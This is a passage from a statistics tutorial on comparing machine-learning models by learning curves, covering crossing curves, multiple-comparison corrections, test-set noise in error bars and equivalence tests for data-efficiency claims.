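| Gradient boosting | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Small neural network | 27.9% | 16.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | 42.6% |

The t-test treats the 25 repeats as independent although they share examples, which makes it too lenient. The Bonferroni correction makes the test stricter. The low rates for tree-based methods suggest that false positives do not explain most of the total, and some of the causes are known. Linear discriminant analysis does worst when the number of training examples is close to the number of features. Many of the neural network's peaks came from the software, which at certain training-set sizes left only one or a few examples in the last batch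 and so disrupted training. A strange result at a single size is therefore a reason to try neighbouring sizes before explaining it.

All these models had fixed settings, mostly the defaults. Yan and colleagues leave open whether the problems would remain after tuning, so 14% may be too high for a researcher who retunes at each training-set size.

Learning curves that get worse as the training set grows are harder to fit. With a four-parameter power law, the typical squared error of the fit was more than ten times as large for these curves as for the others. This was the error on the points used for fitting, so a prediction beyond them would have even less support.

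Crossing curves also make model selection harder. *Successive halving* saves computing time by training every candidate on a small subset, dropping the worst, and repeating with more data. Yan and colleagues tried it on two groups of five learning methods. It almost always chose the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed. It did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently, because it sometimes dropped the method that would have done best with more data.

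### A crossing on real images

In the lymph-node experiment by Eve and colleagues, the learning curves of two image networks, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, cross in a way that noise cannot explain. The table compares the two networks, with true leads measured on the benchmarking set. The training sizes include the validation images.

| Training images | Better network | True lead (points) | 20-split averages in the right order |
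|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | DenseNet121 | 2.6 | 56% |
| 80 | DenseNet121 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 240 | MobileNetV2 | 0.9 | 82% |
| 400 | MobileNetV2 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 640 | MobileNetV2 | 0.1 (not significant) | 54% |

The first four leads remain significant after Holm's correction for five comparisons. DenseNet121 is better with 24 images and MobileNetV2 with 240, but the difference has almost disappeared by 640.

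A researcher with only one study set would have had little chance of demonstrating this. With 20 splits, the corrected resampled t-test never detected a difference between these two networks at any size. At 24 images, even the averages were in the right order only slightly more than half the time. On a small dataset, a crossing between two measured curves may be real or noise, and the true curves may cross even if the measured ones don't.

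### Common misreadings

The better model at one training-set size may be worse at another, but people often assume that a gap at small sizes holds at all sizes. If the researcher had trained A and B on only 100 examples to save time, she would have seen B ahead by 4.2 points and might have abandoned A, which is better with 800. The opposite mistake is to recommend A to someone with 100 labeled examples because it scored higher with 800.

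Testing for a difference between models at every training-set fraction also gives several chances to find a significant result, so the tests need a correction such as Holm's, even though nested subsets make them dependent.

Reporting only the most favourable fraction has the same effect, but readers can't see the selection. If A and B were equally good at all four sizes, then with five splits and independent results at each size, A's largest lead would average about 1.2 points. If the true curves cross, B's inventor could correctly report that B is better at 12.5% of the data, and A's inventor that A is better at 100%. A paper should show the whole curve even if its claim concerns one point.

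Error bars on learning curves frequently leave out noise from the test set, because researchers draw many training subsets but score them all on the same test examples. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, drew 30 random subsamples at most training sizes to see whether more data would improve predictions of who in the Netherlands would have a child. They scored the survey-based models on one holdout set of 395 people. The best had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76, and resampling the holdout gave a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.83. Averaging over the 30 subsamples does not narrow that interval. Bars showing only the spread between subsamples can still indicate whether the curve is rising, since every point shares the same holdout, but they understate how far the whole curve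 may be too high or too low.

Fractions are misleading when datasets differ in size. In the same study, gains from extra survey data became small beyond about 1,000 people, which was 59% of the available training sample. Gains from population registers became small beyond about 100,000 people, which was 2.5% of four million. The register model therefore needed about 100 times as many people as the survey model before levelling off, even though its fraction was much smaller. The sky-image study avoids this problem by stating that 1% of its labels meant 100 images, whereas 1% would be eight examples in the invented case.

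### Testing a claim of data efficiency

"A is more data-efficient than B" could mean that A is better with few examples, that it reaches B's accuracy with fewer labels, or that it improves faster as data grow. In the invented case, A is not better than B below 289 examples, but it reaches B's full-data accuracy with fewer labels and improves faster throughout. The researcher has to choose one meaning and turn it into a single comparison before she sees the curve.

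*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025), which covers methods that choose which examples to label, describes the plain average over all steps of a learning curve as a popular summary. This average depends on which training-set sizes are included. Model B leads by 0.5 points on average over 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples, but model A leads by 1.0 over 200, 400, 600 and 800. The average is usable only if the experimenter fixes the sizes in advance and can justify weighting them equally.

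If the claim is about performance with few labels, she can choose one training-set size, such as 200 examples, and run the corrected resampled t-test on A's lead at that size. If the claim is about saving labels, for example that A needs only half as many training examples as B, she can compare A trained on 400 examples with B trained on 800, using the same splits and test parts.

A non-significant difference would not support this claim, so she needs one half of the equivalence test described earlier. She chooses the largest loss of accuracy she would accept in exchange for halving the labels, say 2 points, and tests whether A's true deficit is smaller than that.

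A's mean at 400 examples is 80.1% and B's at 800 is 80.6%, so A trails by 0.5 points. If the differences vary between splits as much as before, the corrected standard error is 1.16 points. The test statistic is (2 − 0.5)/1.16 = 1.29, and with four degrees of freedom the one-tailed p-value is 0.13, so five splits are too few to support the claim. With 20 splits and the same averages, the standard error would fall to 0.83 points and the p-value to about 0.044.
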